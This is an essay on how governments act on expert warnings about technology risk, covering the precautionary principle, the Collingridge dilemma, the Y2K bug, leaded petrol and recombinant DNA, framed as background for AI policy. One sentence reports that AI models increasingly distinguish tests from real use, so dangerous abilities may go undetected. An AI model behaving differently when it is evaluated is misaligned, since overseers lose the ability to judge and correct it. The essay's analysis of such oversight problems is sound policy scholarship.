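# How governments act on expert warnings about future technology risks, with AI as the main test

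## What an expert warning asks of a government

An expert warning is a claim by people with recognised credentials that a technology will or may cause serious harm that nobody has yet observed. Scientists have issued such warnings about petrol additives, gene splicing, spray-can propellants and, most recently, artificial intelligence. An official who receives one can ban the technology, restrict it, make its developers test it, fund research, or wait. Waiting is also a decision, and it harms people if the warning turns out to be right.

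An expert warning asks a government to act before anyone has been harmed, on the strength of a calculation, a laboratory result or an argument. Once there are victims, regulators can move quickly, even when the numbers are tiny. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee recalls three chemicals (a hormone drug, a raw material for plastics and a pesticide) that regulators acted against after four to seven cases of very rare cancers or, for the pesticide, of falling sperm production. Officials can seldom check an expert warning themselves, so they depend on the people who bring it. These people often belong to what the political scientist Peter Haas called an epistemic community, a network of experts who share causal beliefs and policy aims and carry them into government.

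### Four claims in one

Most warnings combine four claims that can each be wrong separately, about whether the technology can cause this kind of harm, how likely the harm is, how soon it will happen, and who will be hurt and how.

Suppose a toxicologist warns that a new solvent will give factory workers liver cancer within ten years. Thirty years later, it turns out to have damaged the kidneys of people who drank from wells near the factory. She was right that the solvent was dangerous but wrong about the date, the organ and the victims. Requiring workers to wear masks would not have protected the people who drank the water. A ban would have, though for a reason nobody had given at the time.

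Experts and officials often misunderstand each other on the first two claims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. "This is dangerous" can mean either. Timing is a separate problem, because a warning with no date can never be proved wrong. That protects the person who gives it but is little help to officials who have to budget for it.

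### Two errors, and who pays for them

A false alarm is a case where a government imposed restrictions or spent money to counter a risk that later evidence shows was absent or far smaller than feared. A missed warning is a case where a credible warning existed, the government did little, and the harm followed. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a large collection of case histories, uses "false positive" and "false negative" in much the same way.

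A missed warning mainly harms the people who breathed, ate or worked with the substance, often decades later. Gee argues that such cases happen largely because companies pay for little of the harm they cause, except where victims win compensation, and even then insurance may cover much of it.

A false alarm harms the firms that cannot sell their product and the taxpayers who fund the response. Less obviously, it also harms the people who would have benefited from the product. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) gives the example of the "drug lag". A government that requires long testing before it approves a medicine protects patients from bad drugs, but it also keeps good drugs from patients who need them now. People who die for lack of an unapproved drug rarely know it, so nobody organises on their behalf. Nobody organises for the future victims of a missed warning either,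 because they don't yet know who they are. An official who listens only to the people who come to see her will tend to overlook both groups.

### The precautionary principle

The best-known rule for this situation is the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to put off measures against serious harm. The standard wording, in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, applies only if the threatened damage is serious or irreversible and the measures are cost-effective.

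That is a weak version of the principle, because it removes one excuse for delay and leaves the rest of the decision open. Sunstein, an American legal scholar and the principle's best-known critic, accepts this version. He calls it a truism, but a useful one, because some people do demand certainty before acting. In one poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure the problem was real.

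Strong versions of the precautionary principle go further. The Wingspread Declaration, which scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued after a 1998 meeting in Wisconsin, drops the requirement that the harm be serious or irreversible. It also places the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with the activity. The strictest version, which the legal scholar Richard Stewart calls prohibitory, bans any activity that might do substantial harm unless its backers can show that it presents no appreciable risk.

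Sunstein sees some merit in the objection that this costs too much, but he also grants that paying to avoid unlikely disasters is often sensible. He writes that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention, although the expected toll is one death. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than run a 1% risk of losing $1,980, even though the gamble costs slightly less on average ($19.80). They are buying insurance, and a government can reasonably do the same.

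Sunstein's main objection is that the strong version of the precautionary principle is illogical. It requires governments to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment. But regulation and inaction also create possible risks, so the principle forbids every option. A ban on nuclear power pushes a country towards coal, and a ban on asbestos brings in substitutes, some of which also cause cancer. In 2001 the United States was debating whether to cut the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. The stricter limit might have saved as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred. It might also have driven small water companies out of business and left their customers using private wells with more arsenic than the tap water had. The principle can't settle which limit to choose.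 Sunstein argues that it seems to give an answer only because people focus on one risk and overlook the others. They tend to notice new and vivid dangers and give little thought to the benefits they would forgo.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong version is better understood as a rule that shifts the burden of proof on safety to firms, so that they must research the dangers of their own products. This makes the principle easier to follow, since a company can show its tests but can't avoid all risk. But the drug lag comes from this kind of duty to test, and people still die waiting. The strong version looks most defensible where tests are quick and delay does little harm, and much less so where testing keeps a useful product off the market for years.

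Sunstein sees more promise in refining the weak version so that the response grows with the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

### Acting early and acting late

A government still has to decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a government could change its course cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say how it should change. By the time the effects are plain, firms have built factories around the technology and customers rely on it, so any change is slow and expensive.

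AI has its own version, which is more about knowledge than control. Bengio and colleagues, whose assessment had guidance from over 100 experts and nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, call it the evidence dilemma. In their account, a government that acts early on thin evidence may act needlessly and entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, while one that waits for strong evidence may wait too long and leaves society exposed in the meantime. The dilemma matters for AI because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation takes years.

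Rules made early can become outdated. For example, some apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold and counted in operations (FLOP). Developers have since found ways to get better results by using more computation when the model answers a question, which these thresholds do not count.

A less obvious weakness of waiting is that the evidence may not emerge on its own. Developers keep private much of what they know about training failures and internal test results. Testing has also become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as solid for some harms, such as fake media and security flaws, but dependent on laboratory studies, modelling or theory for others. Their review covers evidence up to December 2025 and makes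 no policy recommendations, but it notes that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce safety evaluations, disclosure duties, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Such measures produce evidence, and if the warning proves false, they will probably have cost much less than a ban.

In 2025 several AI companies decided for themselves to release new models with extra safeguards, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This was a mild form of the strong principle, since the failure to show safety led the companies to take precautions but not to stop the release.

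### The year-2000 bug and the problem of grading

If a government acts on a warning and the predicted harm does not occur, either the action worked or there was little to prevent. Outside observers cannot tell which, so acting on a warning can remove the evidence that it was right.

The year-2000 computer bug is the most expensive example. Early programmers had written years with two digits to save storage space, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. This was a clear case of Collingridge's problem. The fix would have been cheap early on, but according to *The Y2K scare*, by the Australian economist Quiggin (2005), the chance of a low-cost solution had gone by the time politicians took notice in the late 1990s. Experts then predicted widespread failures on 1 January 2000 in bank computers, lifts and air navigation. President Clinton set up a national council to coordinate repairs, and Britain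 and Australia ran similar programmes. Quiggin cites cost estimates of A$12 billion for Australia, which he suspects is too high, and as much as US$500 billion for the world. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* gives a figure of about US$300 billion.

In the first hour after midnight, the worst failure reported in New Zealand and Australia was a bus ticket machine with the wrong date.

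Some countries had done much less about the Y2K bug. Italy's official committee on the bug first met in February 1999, and repairs there covered only critical systems. That November, a British task force advised travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Those countries also saw few problems. The research firm IDC concluded that hype about the bug had cost the world US$70 billion, Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald.

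Defenders of the spending had several answers. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's readiness commission, told the Herald that IDC had looked at places like Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended far less on computers. Quiggin finds that argument absurd for Italy, and adds that old code was supposed to be the problem, so less advanced countries should have fared worse. *Y2K aftermath* (2000), an article in the trade magazine CFO, made a better case that large Italian and Spanish companies had not ignored the bug, and that the countries that went first had paid more and then helped the rest. Quiggin replies that borrowed knowledge would not have been enough if every device really needed checking, and that if it was enough, Australia should have borrowed it too. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem put "Crisis Averted" in the title of its own *Y2K Aftermath*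 (2000). Its chairman, Bob Bennett, said that the press had underreported trouble abroad because people were embarrassed to talk about it (Deseret News, *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*).

Nearly everyone in this argument had a stake. Bennett and Logan had led official efforts against the bug, and Quiggin had publicly called it overblown before the date. Even so, the Italian comparison is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that much of the money spent outside critical systems bought very little. It can't show what would have happened to a large bank that left its old mainframes alone, since Italy repaired its critical systems too. On the four-part test, the experts were right that the flaw existed and badly wrong about the likelihood of disaster. They were also wrong about the form, since the failures were minor and easy to repair. Even the date was less certain than it seemed, since many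 organisations had started their 2000 financial year during 1999. Quiggin points out that no critical system failed then, and he thinks officials should have learned something from that. They probably should have, though repairs were already under way.

Australia's government accounted for its Y2K programme in 17 pages without trying to compare costs with benefits. Quiggin argues that officials overspent to avoid blame. An official who proposed fixing things as they broke would get little credit if she was right and a great deal of blame if anything failed. Backing the full programme was safe, because she could always say that the repairs had worked. In most of the *Late lessons* cases, governments did too little. One plausible reason is that the makers of lead additives and asbestos had a product to defend and the harms took decades to show, whereas nobody made a living from two-digit dates.

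### The eight cases

In each of the cases that follow, people with credentials warned of a harm before anyone had seen it, and officials left a record of their response. Four cases are historical (leaded petrol, recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and the American swine flu programme of 1976) and were chosen to show different outcomes. The other four concern AI: the measures of 2023 to early 2025, the laws that legislators based on forecasts, election deepfakes, and the response to the events of 2026. Much of the AI debate is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. The events of 2026 involve AI agents, which are systems that use tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

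Famous cases are not a random sample. The European Environment Agency's editors chose topics with the help of advisers and assigned them to authors who had often spent years on the subject. Only five of the 34 case studies in the two volumes describe precautionary action, although the second volume also reviews 88 alleged false alarms. Any such collection is missing the warnings that officials ignored and that came to nothing, because these lead to no inquiry or lawsuit and hardly anyone writes their history. Eight well-documented episodes can show how officials reached their decisions and what influenced them, but not how often expert warnings come true.

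## Leaded petrol in 1925: a warning set aside

American officials at first responded well to the warning about leaded petrol. They held a conference, ordered a study and published the results, but Americans kept burning leaded petrol for another sixty years.

An engine gets more work out of its fuel if the piston squeezes the mixture of petrol and air harder before the spark, but the petrol of the time then burned too abruptly and made a "knock" that could damage the engine. Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, and his colleague Thomas Midgley tried one chemical after another to stop it. By Kettering's account in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), this took about 3% of iodine or 2% of aniline, but only about one-thirteenth of 1% of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound. *Ethyl*, a history of the product (Kovarik, 2005), puts the cost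 at a penny a gallon. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923 under the name "Ethyl". The next year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed a company to market it, with DuPont as the main manufacturer of the additive.

Scientists had objected from the start. One chemist who had worked with tetraethyl lead for years called it "a creeping and malicious poison". The Public Health Service asked whether the compound might seriously endanger public health. Midgley replied that the company had considered the question very seriously but had no experimental data.

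Leaded petrol first harmed the workers who made it. By the autumn of 1924, seven men had died at plants in Ohio and southern New Jersey. Then, in late October, five died within a week at a new Standard Oil plant at Bayway, New Jersey. The victims snatched at imaginary insects and became violent, and some ended up in straitjackets. A supervisor said they had probably gone insane from working too hard. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol.

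Within days the federal Bureau of Mines published a study of animals that had breathed exhaust from leaded petrol and called the danger to the public "seemingly remote". A contract gave General Motors control over the results and when they were released. Alice Hamilton, Harvard's specialist in industrial disease, objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and let no lead dust build up. In a February letter, Henderson (1925), a Yale physiologist who had refused to study the additive on General Motors' terms, complained that New York's Public Health Council had in effect approved sales. He wanted an investigating commission at once. The companies suspended sales on 5 May, two weeks before the Surgeon General's conference in Washington.

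### The conference of May 1925

The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, had little power over the people he had invited. No federal law let the Public Health Service regulate a substance like leaded petrol. The Service had no money for an animal study, so it had left that work to the Bureau of Mines. Henderson pointed out that if petrol were a food, the government would already have full authority over it.

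In 1924 Henderson had told newspapers that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause mania in people nearby. At the conference he was more sober. From measurements of exhaust gas in New York, he estimated that someone who spent ten hours in heavy traffic would breathe in about half a milligram of lead. He cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Many painters and printers already carried lead in their bodies, he said, so a little more could make them ill.

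Hamilton warned that lead was a slow, cumulative poison that seldom produced striking symptoms. She said a factory owner might control conditions inside a factory, but nobody could control them across the whole country. David Edsall, also of Harvard, compared garages to house painting. Painters worked on their own and ignored instructions, so governments had started to take the lead out of paint. Their colleague Joseph Aub calculated that adding lead to all American petrol would spread 50,000 tons of it over the country each year. He wasn't certain that this would poison anyone, but he wanted proof that it would not before sales resumed.

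The companies wanted critics to prove that the additive was dangerous. Frank Howard, speaking for them, called it an "apparent gift of God" that would stretch the world's oil, and said that giving it up merely out of fear would be an unheard-of blunder. The history *A 'gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) takes its title from his phrase. Robert Kehoe, the doctor who monitored workers at the Dayton plant, promised that sales would stop "from that moment" if anyone showed an actual hazard, but said that industry could not throw away such a useful material on the basis of opinions.

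The additive's defenders had some evidence. Kettering thought that engines built for better fuel could get at least 50% more out of each gallon, when government geologists expected oil to run short. Henry Vaughan, Detroit's health commissioner, reported on interviews with 170 men who had handled the additive or the petrol for an average of more than 11 months. Nine had been ill at some point, and none of the illnesses seemed to come from the petrol. Vaughan said that those figures did not justify a ban, though he left the question of cumulative harm to the physiologists. That reservation was sensible, because the men could report only illnesses they had noticed, and Hamilton and Edsall were worried about illnesses that go unnoticed.

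### Was there a substitute?

The companies also argued that tetraethyl lead had no substitute. In April 1925 Midgley told the American Chemical Society that, as far as science knew, it was the only available material that would give these results.

This was untrue, and some of the evidence came from his own side. Kettering told the conference that alcohols and aromatic compounds, a family that includes benzol, could run at high compression without knocking. Howard said benzol blends made up 70% of Baltimore's motor fuel in 1923. Kovarik adds that petrol with 10 to 20% ethyl alcohol stopped the knock as well as leaded petrol did, and that Midgley had called alcohol "the fuel of the future" in internal memos. He criticises other historians, including Rosner and Markowitz, for accepting that lead was necessary. Kovarik is a severe critic of the companies, but on this point he relies largely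 on their papers.

The narrower claim that no rival worked in such small amounts is better supported. This made lead the easiest to supply to the whole country. Benzol, one of the rivals, was also poisonous. Howard said that it caused a dangerous anaemia and that Massachusetts had banned it from factories. A ban on lead might therefore have exposed garage workers to more benzol, the kind of substitute risk Sunstein warns about.

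Alcohol was safer than lead and perhaps not much more expensive. Ford, a rival of General Motors, wrote to one of the experts who later studied leaded petrol that alcohol reportedly cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to produce. At that price, the alcohol in a gallon of blended fuel would have cost one to four cents, compared with one cent for the lead, but it would also have replaced some of the petrol.

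Hamilton told Kettering in a corridor that there were thousands of things better than lead. He offered her twice her salary to name one, and she replied that she wouldn't work for him. According to a newspaper report that Kovarik quotes, the conference had planned to hear from people with rival additives but decided at the last minute that other additives were outside its scope.

### The study of 252 men

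The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, pay for their investigation entirely from public funds and get an answer by 1 January 1926 if possible. It also endorsed the suspension of sales.

The committee had about seven months, so it looked for people who had already been using leaded petrol for some time. It found them in Dayton and Cincinnati, Ohio. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes how doctors examined 252 men there and at two lead-using plants, mostly in October and early November 1925:

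| Men examined | Number | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 36 | Ordinary petrol |
| Drivers | 77 | Leaded petrol |
| Garage and filling-station workers | 21 | Ordinary petrol |
| Garage and filling-station workers | 57 | Leaded petrol |
| Factory workers | 61 | Heavy lead dust |

The study included the factory workers to check that its tests could detect lead. To prevent bias, the doctor who took each man's job history gave him a random number and removed any badge that might show where he worked. The other doctors and the laboratories knew him only by that number, although at one of the two plants the lead was obvious to everyone. They looked for symptoms, measured the lead in each man's stools and counted "stippled" (speckled) red blood cells, which can be a sign that the body has absorbed lead.

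Drivers on leaded petrol showed no more lead than drivers on ordinary petrol. Garage workers who handled leaded petrol had absorbed somewhat more lead than those who didn't, and about 15% of them had at least 0.3 milligrams of lead per gram of stool ash, compared with over 80% of the factory workers. None of the men who used or handled leaded petrol had definite symptoms of lead poisoning. The committee (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, as long as the states regulated it and the lead stayed below a set concentration.

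The study could not have detected slow harm to the public. Half the men who used leaded petrol had done so for less than about two years. All of them were working men, so the study included no women, children or people too ill to work. The most serious weakness was that leaded petrol had never made up more than 5% of sales in either city, so the air in Dayton held only a small fraction of the lead it would hold if most cars used the additive. Drivers using either fuel also breathed the same street air, so if exhaust was slightly harming everyone in Dayton, the two groups would have looked alike.

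Committee member Reid Hunt made a very tentative estimate of the general public's exposure. He based it on a test in Ethyl's own laboratory, which suggested that about 70% of the lead stayed in the engine. Independent measurements in the 1960s found far more lead in the streets than he had estimated.

Howell and colleagues took the stippled cells, along with the lead in the stools, as a sign that lead was beginning to build up in garage workers. LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*, an online chemistry text, notes that no blood-lead test was available in 1925, but wrongly claims that nobody understood the stippled cells as a warning sign. Howell and colleagues also admitted that they had studied few people for a short time, that widespread use might create very different conditions, and that even slight storage of lead might eventually cause chronic disease. They wrote that the investigation "must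 not be allowed to lapse" and urged the government to ask Congress for money to continue it. A second conference, with Hamilton present, adopted the report unanimously in January 1926.

The committee's conclusion was defensible on the evidence it had, but the follow-up failed. Although the committee had named the condition that could overturn its finding, it set no threshold, such as a level of sales, at which the government would have to repeat the study. From 1930 to 1976, about 90% of American petrol contained lead, and according to Kovarik, independent research stalled for forty years.

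### The Kehoe standard

Companies kept funding research, which Kehoe ran while serving as a professor at the University of Cincinnati, director of its Kettering Laboratory and medical director of the Ethyl Corporation. The position he had taken at the conference became the working rule. Under this Kehoe standard, a product stays on sale until someone shows it is harmful, and the industry that sells it pays for most of the research.

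The first half of the standard puts the burden of proof on critics, which reverses the strong precautionary principle. That can be reasonable if someone independent is looking for the danger, but hardly anyone was here. A promise to stop selling when harm is shown is worth little if the seller employs most of the people who could show it. A Public Health Service official later called it "extremely unusual" for one small group to do all the research in a field.

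This could delay action even if Kehoe was honest. In 1925 he reported lead in the stools and urine of men with no known exposure. Edsall told the conference that this must be a technical error, since healthy people rarely excreted lead. But government chemists soon found small amounts in ten workers at their own laboratory too. Kehoe concluded that lead in the body was natural, that the body could excrete as much as it took in, and that lead was harmless below some threshold. His research put the threshold at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children, the levels at which clinical symptoms became noticeable. Doctors used these figures to diagnose lead poisoning until 1980, so they did not count children with lower levels as poisoned, even though the lead might be harming them.

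The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist in California. He was trying to date the Earth from the lead in meteorites, and he kept finding stray lead in the air, on clothing and in his own hair. In 1965 he published an estimate that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere held 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. If he was right, the lead levels Kehoe considered natural were the result of contamination. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper for the journal, recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job, but later studies of polar ice and deep-sea sediments confirmed that most of the lead in their upper layers came from human activity.

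### The harm that officials could see

By then the factories had long since dealt with the danger that first alarmed the public. DuPont's manager told the 1925 conference that one of the company's plants had made about 1.75 million pounds of tetraethyl lead without a serious mishap since the last death there, in July 1924. Workers had also died at a second plant, which DuPont had redesigned and reopened. At Dayton, machinery, ventilation and medical checks had reduced the number and severity of poisonings. The government's proposed regulations also covered such places in detail, down to blood tests for workers and floor drains.

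Factory poisoning was relatively easy to act on because the victims were few, worked in known places and were obviously ill. Lead from exhaust reached everyone in small doses, and no doctor could identify anyone it had killed. Hamilton and her colleagues were right about the cause and largely right about who was at risk, but they couldn't say how likely the harm was or when it would appear. Henderson's talk of mania on Fifth Avenue may even have helped the companies, since motorists could see that it wasn't happening.

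Independent research eventually persuaded governments to phase out leaded petrol, which the European Environment Agency now counts among the "widely accepted tragedies". An American court upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's restrictions in 1976. Leaded petrol was off the American market by 1986, and Europe had banned it by 2000. Most developing countries were still phasing it out in 2005. When Chicago banned it in 1984, the New York Times called the ordinance the first of its kind, although the paper had reported on the city and state bans of the 1920s.

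## Recombinant DNA from 1973: controls first, evidence later

Companies sold leaded petrol for decades while the industry paid for most of the research into whether it was dangerous. By contrast, biologists working with recombinant DNA in the 1970s stopped some of their own experiments before anyone had been hurt, accepted strict rules, and got those rules relaxed as evidence came in. When the technology reached European farms in the 1990s, governments there also began with strict rules but kept them much longer.

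### Cutting and joining DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined together from different sources, often from different species. To make it, researchers first cut DNA with enzymes that each recognize a particular short sequence. Time's *Doomsday* describes an especially useful enzyme from Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco, which cuts the two strands at slightly different points, leaving a "sticky" single strand at each end. Pieces with matching ends stick to each other, and another enzyme seals the join. A researcher can splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy when they divide, then put the plasmid into a bacterium. By the next morning, the bacterium's descendants have made billions of copies of the gene.

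The bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli* (E. coli), which also lives in the human gut. If a researcher swallowed a laboratory strain carrying genes from a cancer virus, the bacteria might settle in her gut and spread to other people. Bacteria also pass plasmids to one another, so a gene for resistance to an antibiotic might end up in a germ that doctors relied on that antibiotic to kill.

Accidentally swallowing a culture was a realistic worry. Fredrickson (1991) recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that researchers handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass tubes with only a cotton plug between the liquid and their mouths. Many molecular biologists had learned only the basics of handling dangerous germs.

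In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. SV40 had already contaminated some batches of polio vaccine, and a survey in 1961 and 1962 found antibodies to the virus in many people who had received the vaccine. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object to putting the virus's genes near a bacterium that grows in the human gut. Berg consulted other scientists, some of whom shared the worry, and cancelled the experiment.

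### The halt and the Asilomar conference

Boyer's enzyme soon made such work easy enough for many laboratories to do. He described the method in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of small scientific meetings in New England. The participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Medicine, and a narrower majority voted to publish the letter in the journal Science. They said nobody had yet established a hazard, but they wanted the Academy to set up a committee to study the question.

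Berg chaired the committee, and in July 1974 he, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists around the world, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would link DNA from cancer viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories included Boyer and other leaders of the field, so they were holding up their own work. They wanted the halt to last only until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards, and they asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, to run a programme of tests and write guidelines.

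Nobody could enforce the halt, but scientists seem to have kept to it. Seven months later, from 24 to 27 February 1975, about 150 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, they met to review the science and discuss how to deal with the possible hazards.

Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, argued for crippling the bacteria so that they would die if they escaped. Lawyers warned the participants that they might be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill. On the last day nearly everyone agreed to restart most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments estimated to be riskier, and to keep putting off a few of the most dangerous ones. Nobody had measured any of the risks, so the scientists estimated them largely by how closely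 the source of the DNA was related to humans. They reasoned that a monkey's DNA was more likely than a frog's to contain a virus that could infect people.

### The guidelines of 1976

The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They combined physical containment (barriers around the laboratory) with biological containment (bacteria that could not survive outside it). "EK" refers to K-12, a strain of E. coli taken from a Stanford patient in the 1920s and grown in laboratories ever since.

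| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good laboratory practice |
| P2 | Restricted access during experiments, warning signs, no sucking up of liquids by mouth |
| P3 | Air flowing inwards from the corridor, safety cabinets for work that might release droplets |
| P4 | A sealed building or wing with airlocks, closed cabinets and showers for staff on leaving |
| EK1 | Standard K-12 |
| EK2 | Weakened K-12, of which at most one cell in 100 million could keep the foreign DNA going outside laboratory conditions |
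| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose weakness researchers had confirmed in animals and people |

Each kind of experiment required a particular combination of physical (P) and biological (EK) containment. Cloning random fragments of monkey or human DNA required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Six kinds of experiment were banned, including any deliberate release into the environment.

The guidelines were binding only for NIH-funded scientists, although other federal agencies also adopted them. Companies could ignore them, but many chose to submit their plans for approval.

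The controls did slow some useful work. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to work in a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, Britain's centre for research on defence against biological weapons. Its material was contaminated, and it cloned the rat gene instead. A rival group working with the company Genentech had already got bacteria to make human insulin by building the gene from chemicals, which let it avoid the strictest rules.

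### Cambridge and Congress

Harvard also wanted a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Several scientists there, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, objected, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci took up their cause. The city council held crowded public hearings in June and July 1976. It asked for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work, later extended, and appointed a review board of local residents who did not work in the field. The board questioned experts from both sides for months. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions, such as a city committee to oversee it, and the council agreed.

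Environmental groups petitioned for federal hearings on the research in late 1976, and the next year members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission with power to regulate every laboratory, including those run by companies. None of the bills became law. Legislators disagreed about whether cities could set tougher rules, and scientists, including some who had signed the original warning, lobbied hard against Kennedy's commission.

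Part of that lobbying rested on weak evidence. In 1977 Stanley Cohen, a signatory of the 1974 letter, showed that E. coli could join fragments of mouse DNA to a plasmid inside the living cell. Opponents of the bills took this as proof that recombinant DNA had always formed in nature. Critics answered that Cohen had treated the bacteria with chemicals and supplied them with the DNA. The experiment couldn't show how often bacteria do this in the wild.

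### Testing the fear

The bacteria could cause an outbreak only if they survived in the gut and the foreign DNA passed from them into human cells. Researchers tested both steps.

In 1975, volunteers in Britain swallowed large doses of ordinary K-12. It disappeared from their stools within days, probably because fifty years in the laboratory had left it poorly suited to the gut. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama who had at first wanted a wider halt, then built a much weaker strain, χ1776. It needed two nutrients it was unlikely to find in the gut, and bile killed it. The NIH approved it for EK2 work, but it was so weak that researchers found it hard to grow. By 1977 Curtiss had concluded that foreign DNA in K-12 posed no danger to people.

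That June, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts. Their chairman reported that K-12 could not be turned into an epidemic germ, even by adding genes for toxins. Some participants protested that his report left out a remaining concern that K-12 might pass its plasmids to hardier bacteria in the gut before it died.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, ran the most direct test of the cancer fear. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A tiny dose infects a mouse, which then makes antibodies, so a blood test can detect even a mild infection. Working under maximum containment, the team put the virus's DNA into weakened K-12, using either a plasmid or a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) as the carrier. They gave mice the bacteria, the phage or the purified DNA by mouth or by injection, and tested their blood for antibodies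 some weeks later.

None of the mice that swallowed the material became infected, and neither did any that were injected with live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA. Some mice did become infected when the team injected phage carrying two copies joined end to end. The viral DNA is normally a ring, which the researchers had to cut open to splice it in. The two joined copies probably caused infection because a mouse cell can recover one complete ring from them.

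For comparison, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, gave animals the viral DNA without any bacteria. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice, though a thousandth of a microgram or less was still enough. Mice that swallowed at least a thousand times as much stayed healthy. A gut bacterium carrying the DNA would therefore be a very poor way to spread the virus.

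The historian Susan Wright argues that the NIH designed the tests with publicity in mind. Grist, an environmental magazine, quotes from the transcript of a planning meeting at which one scientist said that using known pathogens made more scientific sense but would be politically wrong. Another called the matter "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The criticism is fair as applied to how the agency chose its questions. Testing K-12 made sense because most laboratories used that strain, but the results are little guide to how a bacterium that thrives in the gut would behave. Grist also reports that the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours and that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. The charge of secrecy is at least too broad, since the team reported the infections from injected phage in Science in 1979.

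### Why the American rules could loosen

The NIH made the first major revision to its guidelines in December 1978, two and a half years after issuing them. It lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted some altogether. For a time after that, it revised the rules about every three months. By the early 1980s, most routine work with E. coli K-12 needed only ordinary good practice.

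The NIH began relaxing its controls before Rowe and Martin published their results. It relied on the feeding studies, the views of the Falmouth specialists and four years of work without a known accident. Biologists had also discovered in 1977 that animal genes usually contain long interruptions that bacteria can't edit out, which made it less likely that a random piece of animal DNA would do anything in E. coli. The polyoma work then supported further relaxation.

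The guidelines were easier to revise because they were an agency's rules. The NIH director could change a containment level after consulting a committee and publishing the proposal for comment. If Kennedy's bill had passed, a commission might have been able to do the same, but Congress would have had to vote again to change a containment level written into the statute. The guidelines also treated each kind of experiment separately, so officials could relax the rules for one without reopening the rest.

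A flexible rule still depends on who decides when the evidence is good enough. In the leaded-petrol case, the government's experts asked for further study and nobody made sure it happened. With recombinant DNA, thousands of scientists wanted the rules relaxed and had a strong reason to produce the evidence for relaxing them. This made loosening likely, but it would have been a weakness if the danger had been real, because few people had as much reason to look for evidence of harm.

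Once the controls were gone, laboratories all over the world did the same experiments with little containment, and no outbreak followed. This made it fairly clear what would have happened without the controls, whereas the year-2000 repairs left people arguing about what would have happened without them. The warning was a false alarm as far as accidents with K-12 are concerned. It delayed some researchers by a few years and led to spending on expensive laboratories.

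### Who decided, and what they left out

The people at Asilomar were judging their own field. In *Reconsidering Asilomar*, Russo describes them as an elite group of scientists, policymakers and journalists. The NIH wrote the rules and also funded the research. Fredrickson, its director at the time, writes that biologists' belief in their right to regulate themselves became the central theme of the controversy.

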